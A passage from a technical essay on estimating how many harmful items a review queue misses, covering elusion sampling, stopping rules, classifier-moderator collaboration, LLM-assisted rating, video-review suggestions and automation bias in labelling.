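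The estimate of recall is also biased upwards. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives a realistic case in which the true recall is 0.25 but the estimates average 0.31. In the 10,000-output queue, if 60 harmful outputs are unread, repeated samples of 500 would give an average estimate of about 0.45 instead of the true 0.40. About one sample in 22 would contain no harmful outputs and so give an estimate of perfect recall. With samples of 100, more than half would. Webber warns that this bias gives people who evaluate their own systems an incentive to keep the sample small. Reporting the confidence interval removes most of that incentive, because a small sample gives a wide interval.

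Courts have ordered elusion tests, including one for a keyword search in *City of Rockford* (2018), a case described in e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. In a later patent dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 documents it had not handed over and found two that it should have produced, according to the decision published by FindLaw. That suggests it missed about 490 documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. Whether this is a lot depends on how many relevant documents Deal Genius had already produced.

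Reading 500 extra outputs in one day would take ten times the safety team's daily budget, but the team could read 20 randomly chosen unread outputs a day for 25 days. If the detector finds 40 harmful outputs on each of those days and the 500 randomly chosen outputs include 3 harmful ones, the estimate is again 0.40, with nearly the same interval. The accuracy depends on how many outputs the team reads, and hardly at all on whether they come from 10,000 outputs or 250,000. But the estimate is an average for the whole period, so it would not reveal a single bad day.

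### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

A detector's scores usually contain some information below the cut-off as well. Outputs just outside the top 50 are more likely to be harmful than those near the bottom, so reading more of them makes better use of the sample. If πᵢ is the probability of drawing output i, and yᵢ is 1 if it is harmful, then:

Estimated number missed = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sampled outputs below the cut-off

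Estimated recall = positives found / (positives found + estimated number missed)

This is the weighting from the section on test collections, and it again requires every unread output to have some chance of selection.

Suppose 54 of the 60 missed outputs are at ranks 51 to 1,000 and the other 6 are further down. With 500 readings spread evenly over all 9,950 outputs, the number missed has a standard error of about 34. If the team draws 250 from each of the two groups instead, the standard error falls to about 19. An evenly spread sample would need more than 1,400 readings to match that. A typical result would be:

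| Ranks | Unread outputs | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Each one counts as | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–1,000 | 950 | 250 | 14 | 3.8 | 53 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 250 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 40/93, or 0.43. Webber's recommended method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for the evenly spread sample with 3 harmful outputs. The upper end improves a lot, but the lower end barely changes, because the 9,000 could still contain about 100 harmful outputs even if 250 readings find none.

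If the team skipped the bottom group because reading it usually turns up nothing, the estimate would leave out those 9,000 outputs, and recall would only be an upper limit, as it was for Blair and Maron. The bottom group is also where the team would find harms that the detector doesn't recognise.

A team can also vary πᵢ smoothly with the score. The variance is lowest when πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability that the output is harmful. Setting a minimum for πᵢ is safer in practice, because otherwise a single harmful output that the detector scored far too low could count as hundreds.

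### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose the reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful outputs they read, whatever their rank, and never flag a harmless one. They flag 32 of the 40 harmful outputs in the top 50 and estimate from their sample that another 48 are unread. The estimated recall is 32/80, or 0.40, which is correct for the detector because 40% of the harmful outputs did reach a reviewer. But the recall of the whole process is 0.32, because only 32 of the 100 harmful outputs were flagged. The eight harmful outputs that reviewers read but didn't flag are in neither the 32 flagged nor the 48 estimated to be unread.

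ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already coded. The test in the O2COOL case partly did this. According to Sidley's summary of the decision, the sampled set included documents that the producing party had read and judged not responsive (not relevant to the request).

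False alarms push the estimate the other way. If reviewers wrongly flag just 0.5% of harmless outputs, they will on average flag 2.5 of them in the sample of 500, in addition to the 3 harmful ones. The estimated number of harmful outputs missed then rises from 60 to about 109, and estimated recall falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The same error rate has almost no effect in the top 50, which contains only ten harmless outputs.

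A second reading can estimate both kinds of error. A more experienced reviewer rereads a random selection of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones, without seeing the first decisions. Then:

Corrected positives = flagged × (share of flagged confirmed) + unflagged × (share of unflagged found to be harmful)

Suppose the second reviewer confirms all 3 flagged outputs in the sample, rereads 100 of the 497 unflagged ones and finds one that is harmful. The corrected count is 3 + 497 × 0.01, or about 8. That raises the estimated number missed to about 159 and cuts estimated recall from 0.40 to 0.20. One changed decision has halved the recall estimate, so a small second reading has the same weakness as a small elusion sample. It would be better to have the most reliable reviewers read all 500 from the start. It would also help to mix the sample with outputs from the queue, as was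 done for Blair and Maron's lawyers, because reviewers who know that a sample is mostly harmless could be less careful.

Even an experienced reviewer may grade the same document differently on a second reading, although Blair reports that the STAIRS lawyers never changed a document from relevant to not relevant, or the reverse, when they unknowingly graded it again. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects results from other studies on overlap, which is the number of documents marked relevant in both readings divided by the number marked relevant in at least one. When the same expert read documents at different times, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.81. Between different professional reviewers, it was only 0.16 to 0.35.

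### A language model against a team of lawyers

Disagreement of this kind largely explains a widely reported result from 2026. The law firm Redgrave LLP compared a generative AI tool with a conventional review on about 45,000 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. The task was deliberately difficult, because mentioning opioids or sales was not enough to make a document responsive. In the conventional review, an older machine-learning tool ranked the documents and a team of reviewers (24 people, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*) decided which were responsive. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. By that standard, the AI tool had a recall of 88% and the conventional review 64%.

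Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and argue that the comparison is unfair. The conventional review counted a document only if the reviewers also accepted it, whereas the AI tool's choices went straight through. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no process that gave them the final say could have a recall much above 66%. When both tools are treated alike, the AI tool no longer leads:

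| Who has the final say | Recall, AI tool | Recall, older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, for the older tool only (original comparison) | 88% | 64% |
| Reviewers, for both | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool, for both | 88% | 97.2% |

The bottom row compares the tools at different budgets. The older tool selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, so its recall of 97.2% is not impressive, and its precision would have been only about 9%. The AI tool's precision was 28.6%, which implies it selected about 10,000 documents. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that sending everything the older tool selected would probably cost too much.

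Their fairer alternative is a program trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, which roughly matched the AI tool at both of its usable cut-offs. They developed this method, so they are not neutral judges of it. The sample contains only 73 responsive documents, so the estimates are imprecise. For instance, the 95% interval for the AI tool's recall is 78% to 94%. The safest conclusion is that this study does not show either approach to be better.

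The two cut-offs are a problem for a team with a fixed budget. The AI tool sorts documents into a few categories, such as "responsive" and "highly responsive", so the team cannot use it to pick out the best 50 within a category. The team needs a score for each output or some other way to break ties.

*Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), from the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that no court or other authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive.

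### When to stop reading

A team with a budget of 50 outputs stops after reading 50. Lawyers reviewing documents and researchers collecting every study on a medical question often read until they reach a target recall instead. Their stopping rules can help a safety team decide how large its budget should be.

Under a widely used stopping rule, reviewers label a random sample of the whole collection, then work down the ranking and track the share of the sample's positives they have reached. This share estimates recall, and they stop as soon as it meets the target. Lewis and colleagues show that recall under this rule falls short of the target on average. Because reviewers check the estimate after every batch and stop the first time it meets the target, they are more likely to stop when it is too high.

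If the sample contains r positives, average recall when reviewers reach the j-th positive is about j/(r + 1). With ten positives and a target of 50%, the team stops at the fifth, when average recall is 5/11, or 45%. Lewis and colleagues' simplest correction requires at most one more positive. But a rule that meets the target on average will still miss it in many individual reviews, and courts have penalised parties for missing targets they had promised to meet.

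To get a guarantee, Lewis and colleagues set j high enough that stopping too early is unlikely. If recall is still below the target t, the chance of having reached j of the r sample positives is at most the chance that a binomial variable with r trials and success probability t is at least j. With a target of 80% and 95% confidence, a team whose sample has 20 positives must reach all 20, by which point recall averages 95%. With 100 positives, it must reach 87, and recall averages 86%. The smaller sample needs less labelling at the start, but reviewers then read much further down the ranking than they need to. Lewis and colleagues find that a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all scenarios.

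A team may not be able to use this when harms are rare. At a base rate of 1%, finding 100 positives would take about 10,000 readings, which is the entire queue in the example. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) mentions samples with about 385 relevant documents, the number needed to estimate recall to within five percentage points. Finding that many at the same base rate would take about 38,500 readings.

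Heuristic stopping rules need no random sample. Cormack and Grossman note that reviewers can judge whether to continue by how often they still find relevant documents. If ranks 41 to 50 contained seven harmful outputs, the next ten are probably worth reading too. This is a sensible way to use spare time, but a run of harmless outputs is weak evidence that little harm remains, since harms the detector misses could be anywhere further down the ranking.

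*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes another approach, AutoStop, which combines review and sampling. It changes how the system picks documents so that the ones reviewers read also provide an unbiased estimate of the total number of relevant documents. Reviewers can stop when the estimated recall reaches the target, or wait until a confidence interval supports it. Lewis and colleagues point out that most legal teams can't use such methods because their commercial software doesn't let them change how it selects documents. A team that runs its own detector could, although memory may be a limit. AutoStop's estimation step needs about 20 GB for 15,000 documents, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of documents, so 100,000 outputs would need nearly 900 GB.

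## Comment moderation with limited moderator time

In most of the review queues described so far, nothing happens to an item unless a person reads it. In many comment sections, however, a classifier publishes or removes most comments by itself, and moderators read only a few. Moderators can spend their time finding toxic comments or correcting the classifier's mistakes, but the best queue for one of these tasks is often a poor queue for the other.

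*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed ways to measure the second use. In its setup, moderators can read a fraction α of all comments (k/N in the earlier notation). The classifier gives each comment a review score and a probability p of being toxic. Moderators read the comments with the highest review scores, and the classifier decides the rest.

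The classifiers learned from about 200,000 comments that Wikipedia editors left on discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. Kivlichan and colleagues tested them on Wikipedia comments and on one million comments from about 50 English-language news sites. They used the news comments to imitate a platform whose users discuss topics that the training data doesn't cover. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, compared with about 2.5% (50,350 of 1,999,514) of the comments in Civil Comments, the source of the news comments.

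Accuracy is a poor guide when only 2.5% of comments are toxic, because a system that publishes everything is right 97.5% of the time. The plain classifier was much worse on the news sites than on Wikipedia at ranking toxic comments above the rest. Its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, even though its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%.

### Accuracy of the classifier and moderators together

Oracle-model collaborative accuracy is the share of all comments that end up with the right decision, assuming that moderators are never wrong. Review efficiency is the share of the comments moderators read that the classifier would have got wrong. A short derivation connects them:

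1. A comment ends up with the right decision if the classifier is right, or if the classifier is wrong and moderators read the comment. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up.
2. The probability that the classifier is right is its ordinary accuracy.
3. The probability that moderators read a comment is α, and the classifier is wrong on a share efficiency(α) of what they read. The probability of both is α × efficiency(α).

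This gives:

Accuracy(α) = accuracy + α × efficiency(α)

If a classifier is 96% accurate, moderators read 2% of comments, and half of those are classifier errors, collaborative accuracy is 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 97%. Review efficiency has the same kind of ceiling as P@k. This classifier is wrong on 4% of comments, so if moderators read 10%, efficiency cannot exceed 0.40.

Collaborative accuracy depends on the threshold of p above which the classifier calls a comment toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a collaborative AUC. They vary that threshold while moderators correct the same comments each time, then calculate the area under the resulting curve.

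### Ten comments in two queues

The usual queue puts the comments with the highest p first. Kivlichan and colleagues compared it with a queue ordered by uncertainty, p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. Suppose there are ten comments, moderators can read four, and the classifier calls a comment toxic if p is above 0.5:

| Comment | p | Toxic? | Classifier | In toxicity queue | In uncertainty queue |
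|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes | right | read | |
| B | 0.95 | yes | right | read | |
| C | 0.90 | yes | right | read | |
| D | 0.80 | no | wrong | read | |
| E | 0.65 | no | wrong | | read |
| F | 0.56 | yes | right | | read |
| G | 0.45 | yes | wrong | | read |
| H | 0.30 | no | right | | read |
| I | 0.10 | no | right | | |
| J | 0.03 | yes | wrong | | |

The toxicity queue has a higher P@4 than the uncertainty queue (0.75 versus 0.50) but a lower review efficiency (0.25 versus 0.50). The classifier alone is right on six comments, so collaborative accuracy is 0.70 with the toxicity queue and 0.80 with the uncertainty queue.

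The classifier has labeled every comment at the top of a toxicity queue as toxic, so its only errors there are the comments that are not toxic, and review efficiency equals 1 − P@k. As the detector improves, P@k rises and moderators find fewer errors to correct in this queue.

But if the platform removes nothing without a moderator's approval, every unread comment stays up. Each toxic comment is then an error that a moderator would correct by reading it, so review efficiency equals P@k. The choice between the measures therefore depends on what happens to unread items. A safety team whose detector only sorts outputs for reading should use P@k, while a team whose detector also blocks outputs automatically has reason to measure review efficiency too.

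With either queue, moderators miss comment J, which is toxic even though the classifier gives it a very low probability of being toxic. To find errors like this, they need to read a random sample of the unread comments, as in the elusion test.

### Results for classifiers of 2021

Kivlichan and colleagues tested five versions of BERT, a language model that was standard for classification at the time. Monte Carlo dropout averages ten predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. A deep ensemble averages ten separately trained models. SNGP changes the network so that it expresses less confidence about unfamiliar text, and the fifth version is an ensemble of SNGP models. They trained each version with an ordinary loss function and with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy comments. These are the results on the news comments, with the ordinary loss first:

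| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.3% / 98.0% | 0.780 / 0.801 | 0.358 / 0.302 |
| SNGP | 96.4% / 97.8% | 0.770 / 0.800 | 0.366 / 0.318 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.7% / 97.9% | 0.781 / 0.801 | 0.371 / 0.319 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.3% / 98.0% | 0.785 / 0.804 | 0.348 / 0.304 |
| SNGP ensemble | 96.3% / 97.9% | 0.775 / 0.800 | 0.366 / 0.321 |

The last column shows how well uncertainty identifies the classifier's errors, measured by the area under a precision-recall curve. Focal loss made the classifiers more accurate but made their uncertainty worse at identifying errors.

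The uncertainty queue had a higher collaborative AUROC than the toxicity queue on both test sets, at every budget from 0.1% to 20% of comments. On Wikipedia, changing the queue helped more than any change of classifier. Kivlichan and colleagues reported a gain of more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency, but only about 0.01 in collaborative AUROC. The best classifier with the uncertainty queue was the SNGP ensemble on Wikipedia and the deep ensemble on the news comments, both with focal loss. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency but never the highest collaborative AUROC, because its predictions on unread comments were worse.

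With the ordinary loss, the toxicity queue led to more corrected errors than the uncertainty queue once moderators read more than roughly 10–15% of the Wikipedia comments, or about 2% of the news comments. With focal loss, the toxicity queue's review efficiency never exceeded the uncertainty queue's.

Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that this happens because false alarms are more common than missed toxic comments. A toxicity queue starts with comments that the classifier labels correctly and reaches the doubtful ones later. Once moderators have read everything the classifier labeled toxic, they have corrected every false alarm. Given the base rates and accuracies above, plain BERT labeled at most about 17% of Wikipedia comments and 6% of news comments as toxic, so moderators using a toxicity queue get through the false alarms much sooner on the news sites.

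### What later studies have found

Uncertainty ranking treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments with unequal costs: 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one and 0.5 for a human review. If p is an accurate probability that a comment is toxic, the better automatic decision has an expected cost of 5p or 1 − p, whichever is lower. That cost is highest when p is 1/6, so moderators should start with comments near that value rather than 0.5. Human review lowers the expected cost only if p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

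The results matched this calculation. On a summary measure of cost, where lower is better, ordering the queue by expected cost scored 0.505, random order scored 0.546, and ordering by closeness to a corrected probability of 0.5 scored 0.554. Ordering by closeness to 0.5 on the model's uncorrected scores did as well as expected cost, but by coincidence. The model's scores overstated toxicity so much that an uncorrected 0.5 corresponded to a probability of 0.24.

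Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, using the probabilities of its possible answers and its stated confidence. They report better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than with existing uncertainty measures. In their setting, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so reviews save money only if review efficiency (the share of reviews that catch an error) is above 0.64. However, their printed cost formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts one for each caught error. This counts the same error twice and lowers the break-even point to 0.32, so using the formula would send too many comments to moderators.

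Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, measured a review efficiency of 0.35 to 0.42 on Civil Comments, so their classifiers had correctly classified more than half of the comments they referred to moderators. These figures are not comparable with the 2021 figures, because 38.5% of the comments in their subset were toxic. They criticise review efficiency for ignoring ambiguous text and poor labels, and add a measure of how many ambiguous comments the system finds.

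A review queue can also be designed to find comments that people disagree about. In Yadav's test, the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance at finding them, with an AUROC of 0.46. Asking the model about six kinds of toxicity and measuring how borderline its answers were raised this to 0.75, but the same method scored only 0.52 on a hate-speech dataset. On that dataset, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, reached 0.72 by giving a language model five moderator roles and comparing the verdicts and reasons. Simpler signals scored 0.61 to 0.68. Their method needs five generated answers per comment. They also defined disagreement differently from Yadav, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

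Research still uses queues ranked by toxicity. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates moderators who read the tweets with the highest hate scores, and measures recall at k, the share of all hateful tweets that they reach. On average across languages, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful, so precision there averaged at most 0.62. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) instead ranks language-model answers partly by how much a reviewer's correction would help.

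Classifiers have also changed since 2021. Yadav compared 14 recent large models on 56 comments, too few to rank the models, and found AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91. Five open models built to screen for unsafe content scored 0.57 to 0.83 on a separate set of 435 comments. Yadav suggests that their developers tuned them to flag clear violations rather than to rank borderline comments. The 2021 budgets at which one queue overtakes the other are therefore unlikely to hold for current systems. The formula for collaborative accuracy still holds if moderators are always right.

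### When moderators miss toxic comments

Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect moderators are a simplification. Yadav's study also treats a moderator's decision as final.

Suppose moderators miss a share m of the toxic comments they read and never call an acceptable comment toxic. Every toxic comment they miss ends up with the wrong decision, even if the classifier had it right. Of the comments they read, a share m × P@k is therefore still wrong afterwards, and the formula becomes:

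Accuracy(α) = accuracy + α × (efficiency(α) − m × P@k)

Moderators' mistakes do the most damage in a queue with a high P@k, because there are more toxic comments to miss. If the classifier has labeled every comment in the queue toxic, and moderators miss 20% of the toxic ones (m = 0.2) but make no other mistakes, review makes the final decisions worse whenever P@k is above 0.83. A platform could avoid this by requiring a second opinion before a moderator overturns a label the classifier assigned with high confidence.

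The test labels may have the same gaps, because people with similar habits wrote them. If the labels miss exactly the comments that moderators miss, every moderator decision matches its label and moderators appear to be perfect. These are the expected values for the ten comments when m is 0.2:

| | Toxicity queue | Uncertainty queue |
|---|---|---|
| True P@4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| P@4 on the incomplete labels | 0.60 | 0.40 |
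| True review efficiency | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Review efficiency on the incomplete labels | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Collaborative accuracy with perfect moderators | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Actual collaborative accuracy | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Collaborative accuracy on the incomplete labels | 0.72 | 0.76 |

P@4 falls by a fifth for both queues, as the propensity formula predicts, but review efficiency can rise. When a moderator wrongly clears comment A, the mistake appears in the incomplete labels as a corrected false alarm. The toxicity queue gains most from such mistakes, and its measured disadvantage in accuracy shrinks from 0.12 to 0.04. Careless moderators can also make the queue look more efficient on a live platform that measures review efficiency by how often moderators overrule the classifier.

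If the labels instead missed a different fifth of the toxic comments, independently of the moderators, measured accuracy would be 0.62 and 0.70. Both values would be too low, but the gap of 0.08 would be closer to the true gap.

Real moderators miss some kinds of comment more often than others. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares groups of reviewers by how much they reduce the toxicity that different people perceive. When five reviewers decided by majority, reviewers matched to Reddit's users reduced toxicity for women by 5.0 percentage points less than nationally representative reviewers did, while the difference for men was 0.8 points. A queue that surfaces many comments women find toxic would lose more of its measured P@k with the Reddit-like group, which could reverse a comparison between queues, as any uneven propensity can.

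### Language models working with human raters

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could save raters' time and catch their mistakes. The test data included 40,000 English comments that Google's raters had judged to violate one of four policies (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 that raters had judged acceptable. The model was PaLM 2, which is now several generations old. Its prompt contained the policy and five similar comments with the raters' verdicts, and the score was the probability it gave to the answer "Yes".

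They simulated four ways of dividing the work, with equal numbers of violating and acceptable comments for each policy:

| Arrangement | What the model does | Result across the four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Removes harmless comments from the queue | Removes 85–99% of acceptable comments while keeping 95% of violations, or 55–98% while keeping 99% |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on clear violations without a rater | Catches 49–99.7% of violations at 95% precision |
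| Autonomous rating | Decides every comment | Agrees with raters on 90–98% of comments |
| Checking raters | Sends disagreements to more raters | Disagrees on 7.4% of decisions |

The precision figures depend on the equal mix. If only 10% of comments were violations, the same escalation rule would have a precision of about 68%. At the 2.5% base rate of Civil Comments, its precision would be about 33%, so most of the automatic removals would be mistakes.

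Researchers reread 400 of the disagreements and agreed with the model in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy. At those rates, the raters were wrong and the model was right in about 3% of all decisions. This estimate is rough because the researchers were not trained raters and lacked the surrounding conversation. It also excludes mistakes that both the model and the raters made.

A separate check of 100 comments that raters had called acceptable found that 8 might be violations and another 15 were impossible to judge without context. An 8% error rate matters more when raters call most comments acceptable. If they mark 10% of a queue as violations and 8% of the remaining comments are also violations, they catch only about 58% of all violations. Because only 100 comments were checked, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

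Thomas and colleagues also ran two pilots on a live queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies, where raters reject about 90% of reports. In the first, the model scored 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting any decision. A cut-off that kept 95.1% of the violations would have removed 41.5% of the queue, far less than in the simulations. This pilot used a single prompt with simplified versions of all the policies, which may explain part of the gap. Violations would have risen from about 10% to 16% of the reports that raters read, and the same raters could have handled about 70% more reports. However, the 95.1% is measured against the raters' verdicts, so it doesn't count violations that the raters missed.

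In the second pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a policy. Raters who chose to use this feature judged more than 500 items over two weeks. Compared with the previous two weeks, their precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in reading time. Higher recall among raters improves both their decisions and the labels for later tests. But the raters were volunteers and there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from easier items or extra care during a trial. Highlighting could also make raters more likely to agree with the model, a risk that Thomas and colleagues mention. Raters might then miss the same violations as the model, and comparing their verdicts with the model's would no longer reveal those violations.

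## Video review under hundreds of policies

A video can run for an hour, far longer than a comment takes to read, and raters may have hundreds of policies to apply to it. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system for raters who mark which segments of a video break which policies. The policies form a taxonomy in which broad categories, such as violence and nudity, each contain many specific violations, such as animal abuse or graphic violence in video games.

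### How labels go missing

Raters have limited time for each video, so they choose which parts to watch and can miss a brief violation elsewhere. They also have to remember the policies. A rater might watch a scene closely, record graphic violence and forget that the policy on animal abuse applies too.

Before the new system, the only negative labels came from videos in which raters had marked no violations. Deodhar and colleagues call these negatives "weak" because a violation could be in a part that nobody watched. Such a segment is unjudged, as is one that a rater watched without thinking of the relevant policy. The second gap is harder to detect because a viewing log would show which minutes a rater skipped but not which policies the rater forgot.

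People leave out labels even when the list is short. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled over 10,000 texts for nine attributes of the speaker, such as "vegetarian". Their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. These figures come from texts chosen mainly because a language model had disagreed with the annotators, so recall on the whole dataset was probably higher.

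Asking a second reviewer whether anything is missing may not help much. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave language models answer lists to repair, some with two wrong entries added and others with two correct entries removed. The models caught wrong entries 2.3 to 7.1 times as often as omissions. The largest model had the smallest gap, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions to each already complete list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises the explanation, which is that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name, so confirming that nothing is missing means listing everything again. This probably applies to people too, although the experiment tested only models.

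### From scores to suggestions

Deodhar and colleagues' remedy relies on people finding it easier to check a suggestion than to produce a label from scratch. The system works in four steps:

1. A model looks at the images and sound in a short window of the video and gives a score for each policy. The window then moves forward by one frame, until it reaches the end.
2. For each policy, the system picks the score threshold with the highest recall, as long as precision is at least 40%.
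3. Stretches of video above the threshold become suggested segments. The system merges segments less than 3% of the video's length apart.
4. The system ranks the segments by their highest score and by the severity of the policy, and marks the top N on the video's timeline. Raters accept or reject each one, and can add their own.

Suppose that, for one policy, a high threshold gives 50 suggestions, 40 of them right; a lower one gives 175, with 70 right; and the lowest gives 300, with 90 right. The system chooses the middle threshold because its precision is exactly 40%, while the lowest threshold's is only 30%. If the system calculates precision from old, incomplete labels, it may reject a low threshold whose true precision is high enough.

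Deodhar and colleagues chose both the 40% minimum and N through user studies, but they do not report N. They call this version V2, and it covered 18 policies. An earlier version, V1, drew a line graph of the model's scores along the timeline for seven common policies. Graphs for hundreds of policies would have cluttered the screen, but a short ranked list can draw on any number of policies.

### What changed for the raters

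The trial used 150 experts and 400 generalists who review videos for a living. One expert and two generalists independently reviewed each video, and the expert's decision counted as the truth. The experts had a better record than the generalists and no fixed productivity targets, so they could watch more of each video. Precision and recall refer to the final decision on the whole video, such as whether to take it down:

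| Comparison | Sample | Videos | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 against no suggestions | All traffic | 3,456 | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| V2 added to V1 | All traffic | 2,914 | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| V1 against no suggestions | Only videos with suggestions | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| V2 added to V1 | Only videos with suggestions | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% |

These are relative changes, and Deodhar and colleagues do not give the underlying values. A 14.3% gain could mean that recall rose from 0.35 to 0.40 or from 0.70 to 0.80. They also give no confidence intervals. Between 13% and 20% of the videos with suggestions broke a policy, so the 14.3% gain is based on only about 90 to 140 violating videos.

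For violence, V2 gave suggestions for nine policies instead of two, and recall was 35% higher than with V1. This fits the idea that raters had been forgetting policies. But V2 also replaced the graphs with marked segments, so some of the gain may come from the clearer display.

Raters also submitted 24% more segment annotations per video with V2 than with V1, with 3% more review time. This is the closest the study comes to measuring missing labels, but it is indirect. Nobody checked the extra segments against the experts' segments, and a rater can make the right decision on a video with five violations after finding only one.

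### Acceptance rate as precision at k

Raters accepted 35% of the suggested segments. This rate is P@k, with the N suggestions as the top k. It is based on the raters' new judgments, so gaps in the older labels do not affect it.

The match is exact only if every video fills its N places, because P@k counts empty places as misses. The ranking also accounts for severity, so a doubtful suggestion about a serious violation can displace a near-certain one about a minor violation. That lowers P@k, but may be justified.

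Of the segments that raters submitted with V2, 56% did not overlap any suggestion. The suggestions probably missed an even larger share of all violations, since raters are more likely to overlook one that the system has not suggested.

Deodhar and colleagues set a minimum precision of 40% and take the similar acceptance rate as a sign that raters were checking suggestions properly. This is weak evidence. If 40 of 100 suggestions are right, careful raters might accept 35 of those and none of the others, while careless raters might reach the same 35% acceptance rate by accepting 25 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones.

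The acceptance rate also depends on how much work a rejection takes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the correct value after each rejection. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the annotation rules. Wrong policy suggestions seem closer to the second kind, because a rater has to know how the policy defines "graphic" to say that a violent scene does not count.

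Rejections are useful because they provide checked negatives. For every 100 suggestions, raters supplied about 35 positives and 65 checked negatives. However, the model scored all of these negatives highly, whereas the recorded negatives in LVIS were a random sample. A retrained model should avoid many of the old model's known mistakes, but raters have not yet judged its new false alarms. Testing it only on the old rejections would therefore overstate its performance.

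### When suggestions shape the labels

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to overlook problems that a system did not flag and to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. In a labelling task, the first error leaves labels missing and the second adds false ones.

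Suppose a set of videos contains 200 violations. The model makes 175 suggestions and 70 are right, so its true precision is 0.40 and its true recall is 0.35. Without suggestions, raters record half of all violations. With them, they record 90% of the suggested violations but only 40% of the others, because checking suggestions takes up some of their time. They reject every wrong suggestion:

| | Labels made without suggestions | Labels made with suggestions |
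|---|---|---|
| Recorded, of the 70 suggested violations | 35 | 63 |
| Recorded, of the 130 other violations | 65 | 52 |
| Total recorded | 100 | 115 |
| Model's observed precision | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Model's observed recall | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The same model appears to have improved in both precision and recall. The higher precision figure is more accurate because people have now reviewed each suggestion, but the increase in recall is not real. The total number of labels has also risen, even though raters find fewer of the violations that the model misses.

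If the next model is trained on these labels, it will get more examples of violations the previous model already recognised and fewer of everything else. A policy that the system never suggests will still have few labels, so later models are unlikely to learn it well enough to suggest it. Tests on the same labels won't reveal this, because the missed violations aren't labelled there either.

Google's figures are not enough to tell whether this happened there. For every 100 segments that raters submitted with V1, they submitted about 124 with V2, of which about 69 lay outside the suggested regions. Deodhar and colleagues do not report how many of the original 100 lay outside those regions. If it was more than 69, V2 drew raters' attention away from violations they used to find.

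They report little evidence of automation bias, and they tested retrained models on labels made without suggested segments, which gives better evidence than testing on assisted labels. Over three months, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 4.9% to 8.6% in three policy areas, while the number of positive labels grew by 12% to 13%. However, the comparison had no control group, so the models might have improved as much with three months of unassisted labels.

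Their other safeguard is that the experts looked beyond the suggestions. They do not say whether the experts also saw the suggestions. If they did, part of the 32% fall in disagreement between generalists and experts after V2 could have come from both groups following the same suggestions.

### Experiments with and without suggestions

Newer experiments measure this influence directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people tagged each quotation from a list of 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, and a control group saw none.

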